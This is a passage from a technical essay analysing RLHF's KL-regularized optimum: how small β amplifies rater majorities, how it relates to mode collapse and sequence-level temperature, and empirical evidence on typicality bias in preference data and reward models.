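β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

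At the optimum for β = 0.15, the first is about 1.3 times as probable as the second. At β = 0.10, the second is 1.8 times as probable as the first, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as probable. In the simulation, the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted.

The change is much more abrupt for complete responses, whose log-probabilities can differ by tens of nats. If one response starts out 30 nats less probable than another but has a reward 2 units higher, the two become equally probable at β = 0.067. At β = 0.1 the lower-reward response is still 22,000 times as probable as the other, and at β = 0.05 the higher-reward response is 22,000 times as probable. The two are within a factor of ten of each other only when β is between 0.062 and 0.072, so no single β could balance many such pairs at once.

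Readers usually care more about the balance between groups of responses, such as stories with happy and unhappy endings, than between two exact strings. The optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two groups by the ratio of their average exp(r/β). Shapira and colleagues use the same averages to compare responses that agree with a user and responses that don't. Two groups with the same distribution of rewards keep their original odds, even if the optimum concentrates on a few strings within each. A model can therefore lose most of its variety in wording but keep its variety in content. It can lose that too if one group contains a few exceptionally high-scoring responses.

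### When raters disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers one response to another, their rewards differ by log[p/(1 − p)]. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives the factor by which the tilt changes the odds:

[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues write the same result for two responses as π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. For an 80/20 split at β = 0.1, this multiplies the reference model's odds in favor of the majority's choice by 4^10, or about a million. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, the optimal policy produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

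With a neutral reference model, the majority's response gets these shares of the output:

| Share of raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the model's output proportions match the raters' preferences. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, so a response that 61% of raters prefer makes up 99% of the output.

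Slocum and colleagues point out that this can also harm problem-solving. Suppose 60% of preferences favor one method of solving a geometry problem and 40% favor another, but only the second works. At β = 0.1, a model that matches the formula has only about a 16% chance of trying the second method at least once in ten attempts. A model that chose methods in proportion to the preferences would have a 99% chance.

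Another of their examples needs a smaller β than they suggest. They say that if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimum will still choose one nearly all the time. If the preference is exactly even, the rewards are equal and the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions. A 52/48 preference gives a 69% share at β = 0.1 and nearly 100% only at β = 0.01. A small β also magnifies errors in the reward, as in the earlier example of the faulty judge. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that mistakes in combining different raters' judgments can look minor in the reward model and still have a large effect after training with a weak penalty.

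Amplifying the majority isn't always bad, because the minority's answers may be mistakes. Slocum and colleagues use a preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If it is, favoring the majority works like taking a vote. But the reward depends only on the size of the split, so the formula amplifies the majority in the same way when the disagreement is a real difference of opinion.

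The reference model can also distort how the optimum reflects the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the trained model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on a small β. At β = 1 the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by the raters' odds, so it matches the raters only if the reference model favors neither response. If the reference model favors response A over response B by 99 to 1, the optimum gives A 96% of the time even when 80% of raters prefer B. If the reference model never produces a response, no reward can make the optimum produce it.

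Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided odds are normal. For each prompt, they drew two responses from the same reference model, based on either Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B. One response was often so much more probable than the other that its share of their combined probability was close to 1. The reward models' preferences between the same responses were much more moderate. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain the lopsidedness.

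Changing β can't fix this in general. In the example of A and B, a β of 0.23 would make the output match the raters' 80/20 split, while a β of 0.1 would make the model output B 99.99% of the time. If 80% of raters had preferred A instead, no β would work, because the tilt would raise the odds of A above 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't remove the reference model's influence.

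### Does the KL penalty cause the collapse?

Slocum and colleagues identify the KL penalty as a cause of diversity loss, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias they describe to it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims instead that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. These claims conflict partly because the papers compare the optimum with different things.

The KL penalty preserves more diversity than having no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues argued. Xiao and colleagues show that without it, if raters split 51/49 between two responses, the model would always produce the one the majority preferred.

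But the protection can be very weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves only that every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That probability could be 10^−43, which is so low that no user will ever see the response.

Compared with the raters' own preferences, or with an even spread over good responses, the optimum can be very narrow. The penalty has a part in this, as we can see by splitting it in two:

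−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E_π[log π_ref]

The first part rewards entropy, and the second rewards text with high probability under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues object to giving both parts the same coefficient and weight them separately instead. With the entropy part alone, equally rewarded responses would get equal probability. The second part restores the reference model's proportions, including any much higher probability for some responses. It also keeps the model from writing gibberish, so developers can't drop it.

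This accounts for Xiao and colleagues' lopsided reference model, but not for the amplification from 80% to 99.9999%. In that case the reference model was neutral, and the amplification came from dividing the reward by a small β. A larger β, meaning a stronger penalty, would have reduced it. Raising β always moves the optimum closer to the reference model or leaves it unchanged. This usually restores entropy, but not always, as the second reward in the four-response example showed.

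Whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the reward, because the optimum depends only on r/β. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), which trained models to predict people's reading behavior, used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500 because its reward, a negative squared error, was so large. Rewards from a Bradley–Terry model are measured in log odds of a preference, so β = 1 has a definite meaning for them, but a checker's score of 0 or 1 has no natural unit.

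Early work on language models avoided the problem by setting a target for the divergence. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when it was below. If someone multiplied all the rewards by ten, a perfect controller would multiply β by ten and reach the same optimum. Some current software uses a fixed β instead, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training code, so the scale of the reward directly affects how much diversity survives.

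Experiments that vary the coefficient generally support the view that the penalty protects diversity:

- *SuperHF* (2023) trained a LLaMA model with its own method, which fine-tunes on high-scoring samples. Without a KL penalty, the model reached the highest rewards but produced very similar completions. With a coefficient of 0.35, rewards were slightly lower and the similarity of completions was almost the same as in the base model.
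- *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared coefficients of 0.05 and 0.075. Raising the coefficient increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did.
- d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model. On a planning task with many valid answers, two correct answers from the initial model differed 91% of the time. After training with a coefficient of 0.3, they differed 93% of the time. Without a penalty, the figure fell to about zero.

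The last result also shows that increasing diversity can reduce how many problems a model solves. On an algebra task, the model trained with the same coefficient of 0.3 produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on only 21% of problems. A method that instead rehearsed the model's earlier correct solutions reached 82%.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to the expected-reward term of the objective. In their analysis of idealized training, an outcome's update is proportional to its current probability, so an outcome that starts slightly ahead pulls further ahead, even of outcomes with the same reward. They write that the KL term "merely opposes this pressure". Their result describes how the distribution changes during training, whereas the tilt describes the distribution at the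 optimum. When several responses share the top reward and there is no KL penalty, every mixture of them is optimal. With any positive β, however small, a model that reaches the optimum produces those responses in the same proportions as the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues trace mode collapse to weak regularization, to the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities, and to reference models that strongly favor one of several equally good answers. This is more specific than their title, which blames KL-regularized training as a whole. The abstract of the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds the type of regularizer to the factors that determine the target. They also set a demanding standard, calling a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability.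 An optimum that keeps the reference model's 15-to-1 ratio between two correct answers fails this standard, even though training removed nothing.

The general claim that KL regularization causes collapse is misleading. A β that is small relative to the reward amplifies small preferences, while a larger β would preserve imbalances already in the reference model. A low sampling temperature would also narrow the distribution, so the kind of reward can't be inferred from narrowness alone.

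### Reversing a temperature change

One way to tell is to try to undo the change. Take the optimum in its split form, π* ∝ π_ref^γ exp(s/β), and raise the temperature of whole responses to T = γ. This raises each probability to the power 1/γ:

π*(y | x)^(1/γ) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(s(x, y) / (βγ))

If training only changed the temperature, s is zero and sampling at temperature γ recovers the reference model exactly. In the four-response example with reward log π_ref, γ is 3. Taking the cube roots of 0.804, 0.174, 0.022 and 0.001 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the original 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, apart from rounding.

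Heating to T = γ only partly removes the effect of any residual reward. Since βγ = β + c, the remaining tilt is the one the residual reward alone would produce with a KL coefficient of β + c. Suppose β and c are both 0.1, so γ = 2, and two responses are equally probable under the reference model but differ by 0.5 in residual reward. Under the optimum, the higher-reward response is e^5, or about 148, times as probable as the other. Heating to T = 2 reduces this ratio to about 12, whereas fully reversing the tilt would make the two responses equally probable again.

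Raising the temperature further would bring them closer together, but reducing the ratio to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of about 7.2. The power on π_ref would then be 2/7.2, or 0.28, and the model would produce far more improbable text than the reference model did. Retraining with a larger β, by contrast, weakens the reward without flattening the reference model's own probabilities.

The test doesn't require sampling at a sequence-level temperature, which is hard to do. Researchers can draw responses to one prompt from the reference model and compute each one's log-probability under both models. The residual reward is uncorrelated with log π_ref across these responses, so the slope of log π* on log π_ref is γ. They can then compute

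(1/γ) log π*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

for every response. After a pure temperature change, this is the same for all of them. Otherwise its variation across responses equals that of s/(β + c). The calculation also works for a trained model that never reached the optimum, because any model has an implicit reward, and the test measures whether that reward is linear in log π_ref.

Token-level temperature is not a substitute for sequence-level temperature. When Slocum and colleagues raised it to 1.4 on a DPO-trained model, the stories became more varied but also contained many non-words. That result doesn't show whether training was a temperature change, because token-level temperature generally can't reverse even an exact sequence-level change. The test also requires a positive γ. For the reward of 0, 0, 1 and 1, γ was about −0.15, so no positive temperature can restore the reference model's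 order.

### Rival predictions

A real reward probably combines both parts. The log-ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimum is then γ times their log-ratio under the reference model, plus the difference in their residual rewards divided by β. The predictions are easiest to compare when only one part is present.

| Comparison | Pure temperature change (c > 0, s = 0) | Residual reward only (c = 0) |
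|---|---|---|
| Entropy under a very weak tilt | Falls at once, in proportion to c | No first-order change |
| Entropy as β keeps shrinking | Falls steadily until only the most probable responses remain | May rise or fall at first; ends at the entropy of the reference model's mix of top-scoring responses |
| Two responses equally probable under the reference model | Stay equally probable | Separate by a factor of exp(Δs/β) |
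| Two correct answers, one 10 times as probable as the other, when the task reward is the same for both | Ratio grows to 10^γ, because the reward is log-probability and not correctness | Ratio stays at 10 |
| Order of responses | Never changes | Can change |
| A response that most raters prefer but the reference model finds less probable | Loses further ground | Gains ground, and takes the lead if β is small enough |
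| Heating whole responses to T = γ | Restores the reference model exactly | Changes nothing, because γ = 1, and the whole tilt remains |

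## How far human preferences follow base-model probability

The optimum sharpens the reference model only if the reward rises with log π_ref. Because the reward comes from human judgments, this requires people to prefer text that is more probable under a language model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people do, and call this preference typicality bias. In their account, the bias would narrow a model's output even if the reward model and the training were perfect, because it is already in the preference data.

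The reasons given for expecting this bias come from psychology. People tend to like what they have seen before, and text that is easy to process seems truer and better to them. They also scrutinize ideas less when those ideas fit their expectations. These findings predate chatbots, so they make the bias plausible but don't show that it affects ratings of a model's responses.

### A slope from tied pairs

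Zhang and colleagues write the reward as a sum of three terms:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the response does its task, α is the weight on typicality, and ε is a noise term that cancels because it depends only on the prompt. This has the same form as the earlier split of the reward, so the sharpening exponent is 1 + α/β. If many responses do the task equally well, as can happen with jokes or stories, r_true is the same for all of them, and RLHF only changes the temperature among them.

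To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of responses that did the task equally well. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which every response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs, two responses to the same prompt had the same correctness rating. They computed the log-likelihood of each response under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating. They also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

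| Base model | Pairs | Estimate of α | Standard error | Odds ratio for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, tied on correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, tied on correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 |

All four slopes are many standard errors above zero, so chance doesn't explain them. Dividing the log of an odds ratio by its slope gives the standard deviation of the difference in log-probability per token between the responses in a pair. For Llama on the tied pairs, this is log(1.42)/0.57, or about 0.6 nats per token. On the full set it is about 1.3, which is why the odds ratio is larger there even though the slope is smaller.

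The effect on any one choice is modest. If one response in a tied pair is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, it has about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. The paper's figure of 17 to 19 percentage points is for a change of two standard deviations, from one below to one above. If the differences are roughly normal, the more typical response should get the higher rating in about 57% of tied pairs. The technology news site The Decoder greatly overstated the result when it reported that raters "almost always" picked the answers the base models ranked most likely.

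### Agreement on four other datasets

Most preference datasets have no separate correctness rating, so the second test in Zhang and colleagues' paper is simpler. They drew 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. These are the percentages for five base models:

| Base model | OpenAI TL;DR | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Skywork |
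|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.4 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 58.0 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 59.6 |

The text of *Verbalized Sampling* puts the rates consistently 4 to 12 points above chance, but its figure shows a range of 1.6 to 11.7 points. With 2,500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about two points either way, so the lowest rate, for Qwen3 4B on TL;DR, is compatible with no effect. The revision of October 10, 2025 still has the mismatch between text and figure. The abstract for the 2026 ICML version also keeps the stronger claim that the bias plays "a central role in mode collapse".

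Zhang and colleagues add that larger models generally show a stronger effect. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger model's rate is at least as high as the smaller model's on every dataset. But the two highest rates in the table are for Qwen3 4B, one of the two smallest models.

The paper attributes these rates to human annotators, but humans did not supply all the labels. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, and Skywork's labels come from a mixture of sources. A language model might favor probable text for reasons that don't apply to people. People judged the summaries in TL;DR and the responses in HelpSteer2, where the average rates are 53.8% and 58.6%, compared with 58.8% for UltraFeedback. Human labels can agree with base models about as often as GPT-4's do, but the rate varies a lot between tasks.

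### From a slope per token to a temperature

Zhang and colleagues don't convert their estimates into a temperature. If we put α = 0.57 straight into their formula with β = 0.1, the sharpening exponent is

γ = 1 + 0.57/0.1 = 6.7

which is a temperature of 0.15. This would be a drastic change, and it would support their claim that typicality bias makes an aligned model collapse onto its most typical answers.

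But the two quantities have different units. The paper's appendix defines the regression's predictor as the difference in *average* log-likelihood, which is the log-probability of a response divided by its number of tokens. The log π_ref in the formula is the log-probability of the whole response. An α of 0.57 therefore means that the reward rises by 0.57 when the log-probability rises by one nat *per token*, which for a 200-token response is a rise of 200 nats in total log-probability.

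To keep the units consistent, write N for the number of tokens in y. The typicality part of the reward is then α log π_ref(y | x)/N, and the optimum becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/(βN)) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among responses of the same length, this still raises π_ref to a fixed power. The exponent moves toward 1 as the length grows, because the KL penalty counts every nat in the response while the reward counts only the average. For 200 tokens and β = 0.1, it is 1 + 0.57/20, or about 1.03. Here are the exponents and temperatures at other lengths, again for α = 0.57:

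| Tokens in the response | γ at β = 0.1 | T at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.01 | T at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 58 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

No single temperature describes this optimum if the responses to a prompt differ in length. The direct reading, γ = 6.7, is correct only for one-token answers. The distribution might sharpen noticeably for short jokes but would hardly change for long stories at β = 0.1. This comparison assumes that the slope is the same at every length, which the regression doesn't test.

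The entropy loss can be estimated in the same way. For 300-token stories whose log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 nats, as in the earlier illustration, the likelihood weight is 0.57/300, or 0.0019, about a tenth of the value used there. If the log-probabilities are normally distributed, typicality bias removes about 4 of the SFT model's roughly 256 nats of entropy per story at β = 0.1, and about 47 at β = 0.01. The bias could therefore matter for long responses when the penalty is very weak, but it accounts for little of the collapse at ordinary settings.

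The agreement rates, which are between 52% and 62%, also rule out the direct reading. If the reward were exactly log π_ref, raters would choose the more probable of two responses 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 nats. At 30 nats, they would choose the less probable one about once in ten trillion pairs. Two 200-token responses that differ by 0.6 nats per token are 120 nats apart. With gaps typically that large, the more probable response would win over 99% of all pairs, and multiplying the reward by 0.57 would barely lower that rate. Under the per-token reading, the expected rate on the tied pairs is about 57%, close to the 57.8% average in the second test.

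### Length can reverse the sign

Dividing by length can also change which response counts as more typical. In the earlier example of a 10-token and a 40-token response, the longer one was less probable as a whole but had the higher average per token. A rater who prefers the longer response in such a pair adds to the evidence for a positive slope if typicality is measured per token, but for a negative slope if it is measured over the whole response.

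Raters often prefer the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a study of how correcting one bias in a reward can shift pressure to another, cites earlier work in which longer responses were over-represented among the chosen ones.

Controlling for length also changed the ranking of models considerably in one set of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues adjust for correctness but not for length. If longer responses also tend to have higher average log-likelihood, perhaps because the model has more context for predicting later tokens, then their α partly measures a preference for length. If longer responses tend to have lower average log-likelihood, their estimate of α is too low.

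Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked how often four preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, gave the preferred response in a validation set the higher likelihood. The models did so 53% to 54% of the time when likelihood was averaged per token, but only 40% to 42% of the time when it was computed for the whole response. By that second measure, the preferred response was usually the less probable one.

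Training had already changed these models, so the figures aren't direct measurements of a reference model. But Chen and colleagues also found that preference training rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses. The likelihood weight c for whole responses could therefore be negative on such data, which would correspond to a temperature above 1. They point out that nobody has a clear way to sample from a length-normalized likelihood. The per-token measure removes an obvious distortion but doesn't describe the distribution the model samples from.

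The description of Zhang and colleagues' second test doesn't specify whether they divided the likelihoods by length. To estimate the exponent in the formula, researchers would need to regress the reward on the log-probability of whole responses, preferably ones of similar length.

### Typicality or quality

An anonymous version of *Verbalized Sampling*, submitted to ICLR 2026, gives another explanation for the 52% to 62% rates. It describes them as the base models' agreement with the preference labels, and concludes that base models lean toward what people prefer even before preference training. Raters may favor text because it is typical, or base models may give higher probability to good text. Without a control for quality, the rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

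The HelpSteer regression controls for correctness, but correctness is only one part of quality. Suppose two responses contain the same facts, but one is garbled or strays from the question. A base model would probably assign that one a lower probability, and a rater would find it less helpful. This would appear in the regression as typicality bias, although the rater was responding to bad writing. Two responses with the same correctness rating may also differ somewhat in correctness.

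If reward rises with log π_ref, the optimal policy is a sharpened version of the reference model, whether raters value familiarity or clear prose. The reason for the slope does matter among good responses, where losing variety does the most harm. If the slope comes mainly from raters rejecting clumsy text, it may flatten once all the candidates are fluent, and raters would then have no preference for the more typical of two good jokes. The regression fits a single straight line, so it can't show whether this happens.

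Zhang and colleagues measure typicality with a base model, but the KL penalty in RLHF is normally computed against the SFT model. If raters favor text that is more probable under the base model, the optimal policy is proportional to the SFT model's distribution times a power of the base model's. This is a temperature change only if the two models' log-probabilities are linearly related across responses.

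α also differs from the likelihood weight c, even when both are in the same units, because c includes any tendency of r_true to rise or fall with log π_ref. If better responses are more probable, c is larger than α, and if raters reward surprising ideas or extra length, c is smaller. An estimate of α with quality held fixed therefore describes sharpening among equally good responses and is less informative about the distribution as a whole.

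### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that requires no training. The user prompts the model for several responses, typically five, with a probability for each. They reason that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but the most likely reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. They prove that if the model has collapsed completely onto one reply per prompt, that reply *could* list the reference model's probabilities accurately, so whether real models do this remains an empirical question.

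The prompt does increase variety. On a semantic diversity score averaged across models, poems rose from 11.4 with an ordinary request to 21.9, stories from 22.2 to 34.7, and jokes from 30.0 to 62.5. But much of the gain came from asking for a list. Requesting five responses without mentioning probabilities scored 18.3 for poems, 29.6 for stories and 58.8 for jokes, which accounts for between 59% and 89% of the improvement.

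*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no advantage over a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers requested, GPT-4o reached a coverage score of 93% with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92% with the plain request and 89% with the Verbalized Sampling prompt.

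Still, the results show that aligned models keep alternatives that they rarely produce when asked for one answer. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 10.8 for diversity in poems with the ordinary prompt and about 30 with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 45.4 for its base model. Either a lower temperature or a tilt toward a residual reward could leave these alternatives in place, so the higher score with Verbalized Sampling isn't evidence for one over the other.

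The same experiment weakens the claim that preference data are the main cause. With ordinary prompting, about 70% of the total drop came before DPO used any preference pairs, as the score fell from 45.4 to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias among raters can't explain this earlier loss, some of which may reflect differences in how base and fine-tuned models respond to prompts.

Later papers have cited typicality bias more often than they have tested it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists it as a root cause of mode collapse. The paper also cites work that traced a recurring story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. That repetition came from specific training examples, so explaining it doesn't require a general preference for probable text.

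Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite the HelpSteer finding but do not retest it. Their own experiments compare how often two model outputs match with how often two human answers match. On survey questions, three of four instruction-tuned models had median match rates 1.6 to 2.9 times the human rate before further fine-tuning. On programming tasks, where the comparison used structural similarity, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than the human ones. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions.

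## How far reward-model scores follow base-model probability

Raters affect training only through the reward model, so the sharpening exponent depends on the reward model's scores. Those scores may follow base-model probability more closely than the raters' choices did, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model. They may follow it less closely if most of what the reward model learned has little to do with probability.

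The quantities to measure are the likelihood weight c and R², the squared correlation between reward and log π_ref across the reference model's responses to one prompt. R² is the share of the reward's variance that the least-squares line explains.

The tilt adjusts log-probabilities by the sum of a temperature part, c log π_ref/β, and a residual part, s/β. Dividing by β scales both parts equally, so at any β, R² is the share of the adjustment's variance that a temperature change could produce.

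The slope also depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared how ten open reward models scored the same single-token answers to one question. The variance of the scores ranged from under 0.001 to about 12 across the models. Two reward models with the same R² could therefore imply very different temperatures at the same β.

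### Two correlations with opposite signs

Tan and colleagues made an early direct comparison of reward with log-probability. They used three 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2, namely a prior model, a reward model trained on helpfulness data, and the RLHF model trained from these two. They drew two responses from the RLHF model for each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 sampling settings, which combined five ways of cutting off unlikely tokens with five temperatures. They then computed the reward and the log-probability under the prior model for each of the 50,000 responses. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38, so more probable responses tended to score higher.

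Tan and colleagues then resampled each setting's 2,000 responses into 2,000 collections of 200,000 draws each, and computed the average log-probability and average reward of every collection. Across collections, the correlation between the two averages was −0.93. They call this a probability–quality trade-off. The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individuals changes direction among groups.

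Their explanation starts from the logarithm of the tilt:

log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

In a large sample from π*, the average of the left-hand side settles close to minus the entropy of π*. Samples with this property make up what information theorists call the typical set, and nearly all large samples belong to it. For such a sample,

average log π_ref + (average reward)/β ≈ log Z − H(π*)

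with the right-hand side averaged over prompts if there are several. The right-hand side is fixed, so if one typical sample has an average log-probability one nat higher than another's, its average reward must be lower by about β. This constrains only the averages, so individual responses can still show a positive correlation.

The correlation of −0.93 is less informative than 50,000 data points suggest. Averages of 200,000 draws from the same 2,000 texts barely differ, so the collections form 25 tight clusters, one for each sampling setting, and the correlation mostly reflects differences between settings. Changing the setting also changes the distribution, but the argument about typical sets applies only to samples from π* itself.

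Still, the clusters give some evidence about the slope. Tan and colleagues found that higher temperatures lowered the average log-probability and raised the average reward, although one comparison between two cut-offs in their text goes the other way. The prompts came from the same pool in every setting, so the change must come from different responses to similar prompts. If raising the temperature of whole responses raises the average reward, reward must have a negative covariance with the aligned model's log-probability. Under the formula, that log-probability is log π_ref + r/β plus a constant, so the covariance of reward with log π_ref alone must be even more negative.

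This inference assumes that the trained model matches the formula and that token-level temperature is a fair substitute for sequence-level temperature. If both assumptions hold, the likelihood weight is negative in the same data that gave a correlation of +0.38. One possible reason is length, because sampling at a higher temperature may produce longer responses, which are less probable as a whole but may score higher for helpfulness.

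### Why pooled samples mislead

A correlation across prompts can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each prompt. Suppose two responses to a short factual question have log-probabilities of −10 and −20 and rewards of 2 and 2.5, while two responses to a request for an essay have log-probabilities of −200 and −230 and rewards of 0 and 0.5. For both prompts, the less probable response has the higher reward, so c is negative. But the correlation across all four responses is +0.94, because the answers to the factual question are both more probable and higher-scoring than the essays. This difference between prompts doesn't affect the optimum, which is defined separately for each prompt.

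Pooling responses across prompts makes a large difference in real data too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied how reward correlates with length rather than likelihood. They sampled 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions from a small Llama model and scored them with five reward models. The correlation between reward and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when they pooled the responses, but only 0.10 within prompts. An earlier method for correcting length bias reduced the pooled figure to 0.04, but the within-prompt figure was still about 0.12.

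Sampling from the aligned model causes a separate problem, because tilting can change the slope unless log-probability and reward are jointly normal. In an extreme case, the aligned model gives all of its likely responses about the same probability. Then log π* is nearly constant, and the logarithm of the tilt gives

r(x, y) ≈ −β log π_ref(y | x) + constant

The slope among these responses is −β, regardless of the slope among the reference model's own responses. Tan and colleagues' correlation of 0.38 therefore can't be used to estimate c or to set a reliable upper or lower bound on it.

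### Likelihood under one particular model

In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues compared reward with likelihood. They took 2,400 user prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response from a pool of 24 language models, and computed the log-likelihood of every response under ten instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They divided each log-likelihood by the response's length in bytes, because the models split text into tokens differently. They then subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value, to show whether a response is unusually probable under that model. Finally, they correlated this difference with the scores of the same five reward models.

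For each reward model, the absolute correlation between its scores and the language models' likelihoods averaged between 0.08 and 0.12. Squared, these averages correspond to about 1% of the variance in ranks. The largest correlation, 0.37, was between the scores of a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen3 and the likelihoods of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but one of them had a correlation of −0.23 with the likelihoods of Gemma 2 9B.

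Subtracting the median removes whatever the ten models agree on, including how fluent and predictable a response is under all of them. This shared predictability is probably a large part of log π_ref. These low correlations therefore measure sensitivity to the style of particular models, and reward-model scores could still correlate more strongly with likelihood in general.

The likelihoods of a reward model's own base model did not predict its scores especially well either. The likelihoods of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had correlations of 0.11 and 0.19 with the scores of two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.10 and 0.17 with the scores of two built on Qwen3. The scores of the two Qwen3-based reward models had correlations of −0.05 and 0.06 with the likelihoods of their own base models.

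Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that reward models slightly favor responses from their own base model's family. They collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and ranked them by the scores of reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen. They compared only the ranks because scores from different reward models aren't on the same scale. Reward models built on each family ranked that family's responses higher than the other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when they separated the reward models by training data. However, they tested the effect of which model wrote a response, not how probable the response was, so their result doesn't show how much reward scores rise with base-model probability.

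Using a reward model from a different family than the model being trained can matter a lot. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu SFT model with PPO at β = 0.05, using several reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Good reward models from the Tulu family, trained on matching prompts, raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to model style may partly explain the gap, but neither experiment tests this.

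### One-word answers

Single-token answers avoid the problem of length. Christian and colleagues (2025) had reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and two similar questions.

Words that are more common in English tended to score higher. The slope was positive and significant in all ten reward models for the "best thing ever", eight for the "greatest" and seven for the "worst". After the researchers controlled for whether words were positive or negative, it was positive and significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers compare this pattern with people's preference for the familiar, and suggest that the pattern may be left over from the base model.

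But a word's frequency in English isn't its probability as an answer to a question. The paper also lists the most probable answers under Gemma models, and these differ from the highest-scoring ones. "The" and "A" are near the top of many of the probability lists, and "Pizza" and "Chocolate" rank high for base models but not for the reward models. A reward that followed log π_ref closely would give all of these high scores. This comparison is only qualitative and doesn't include a correlation coefficient.

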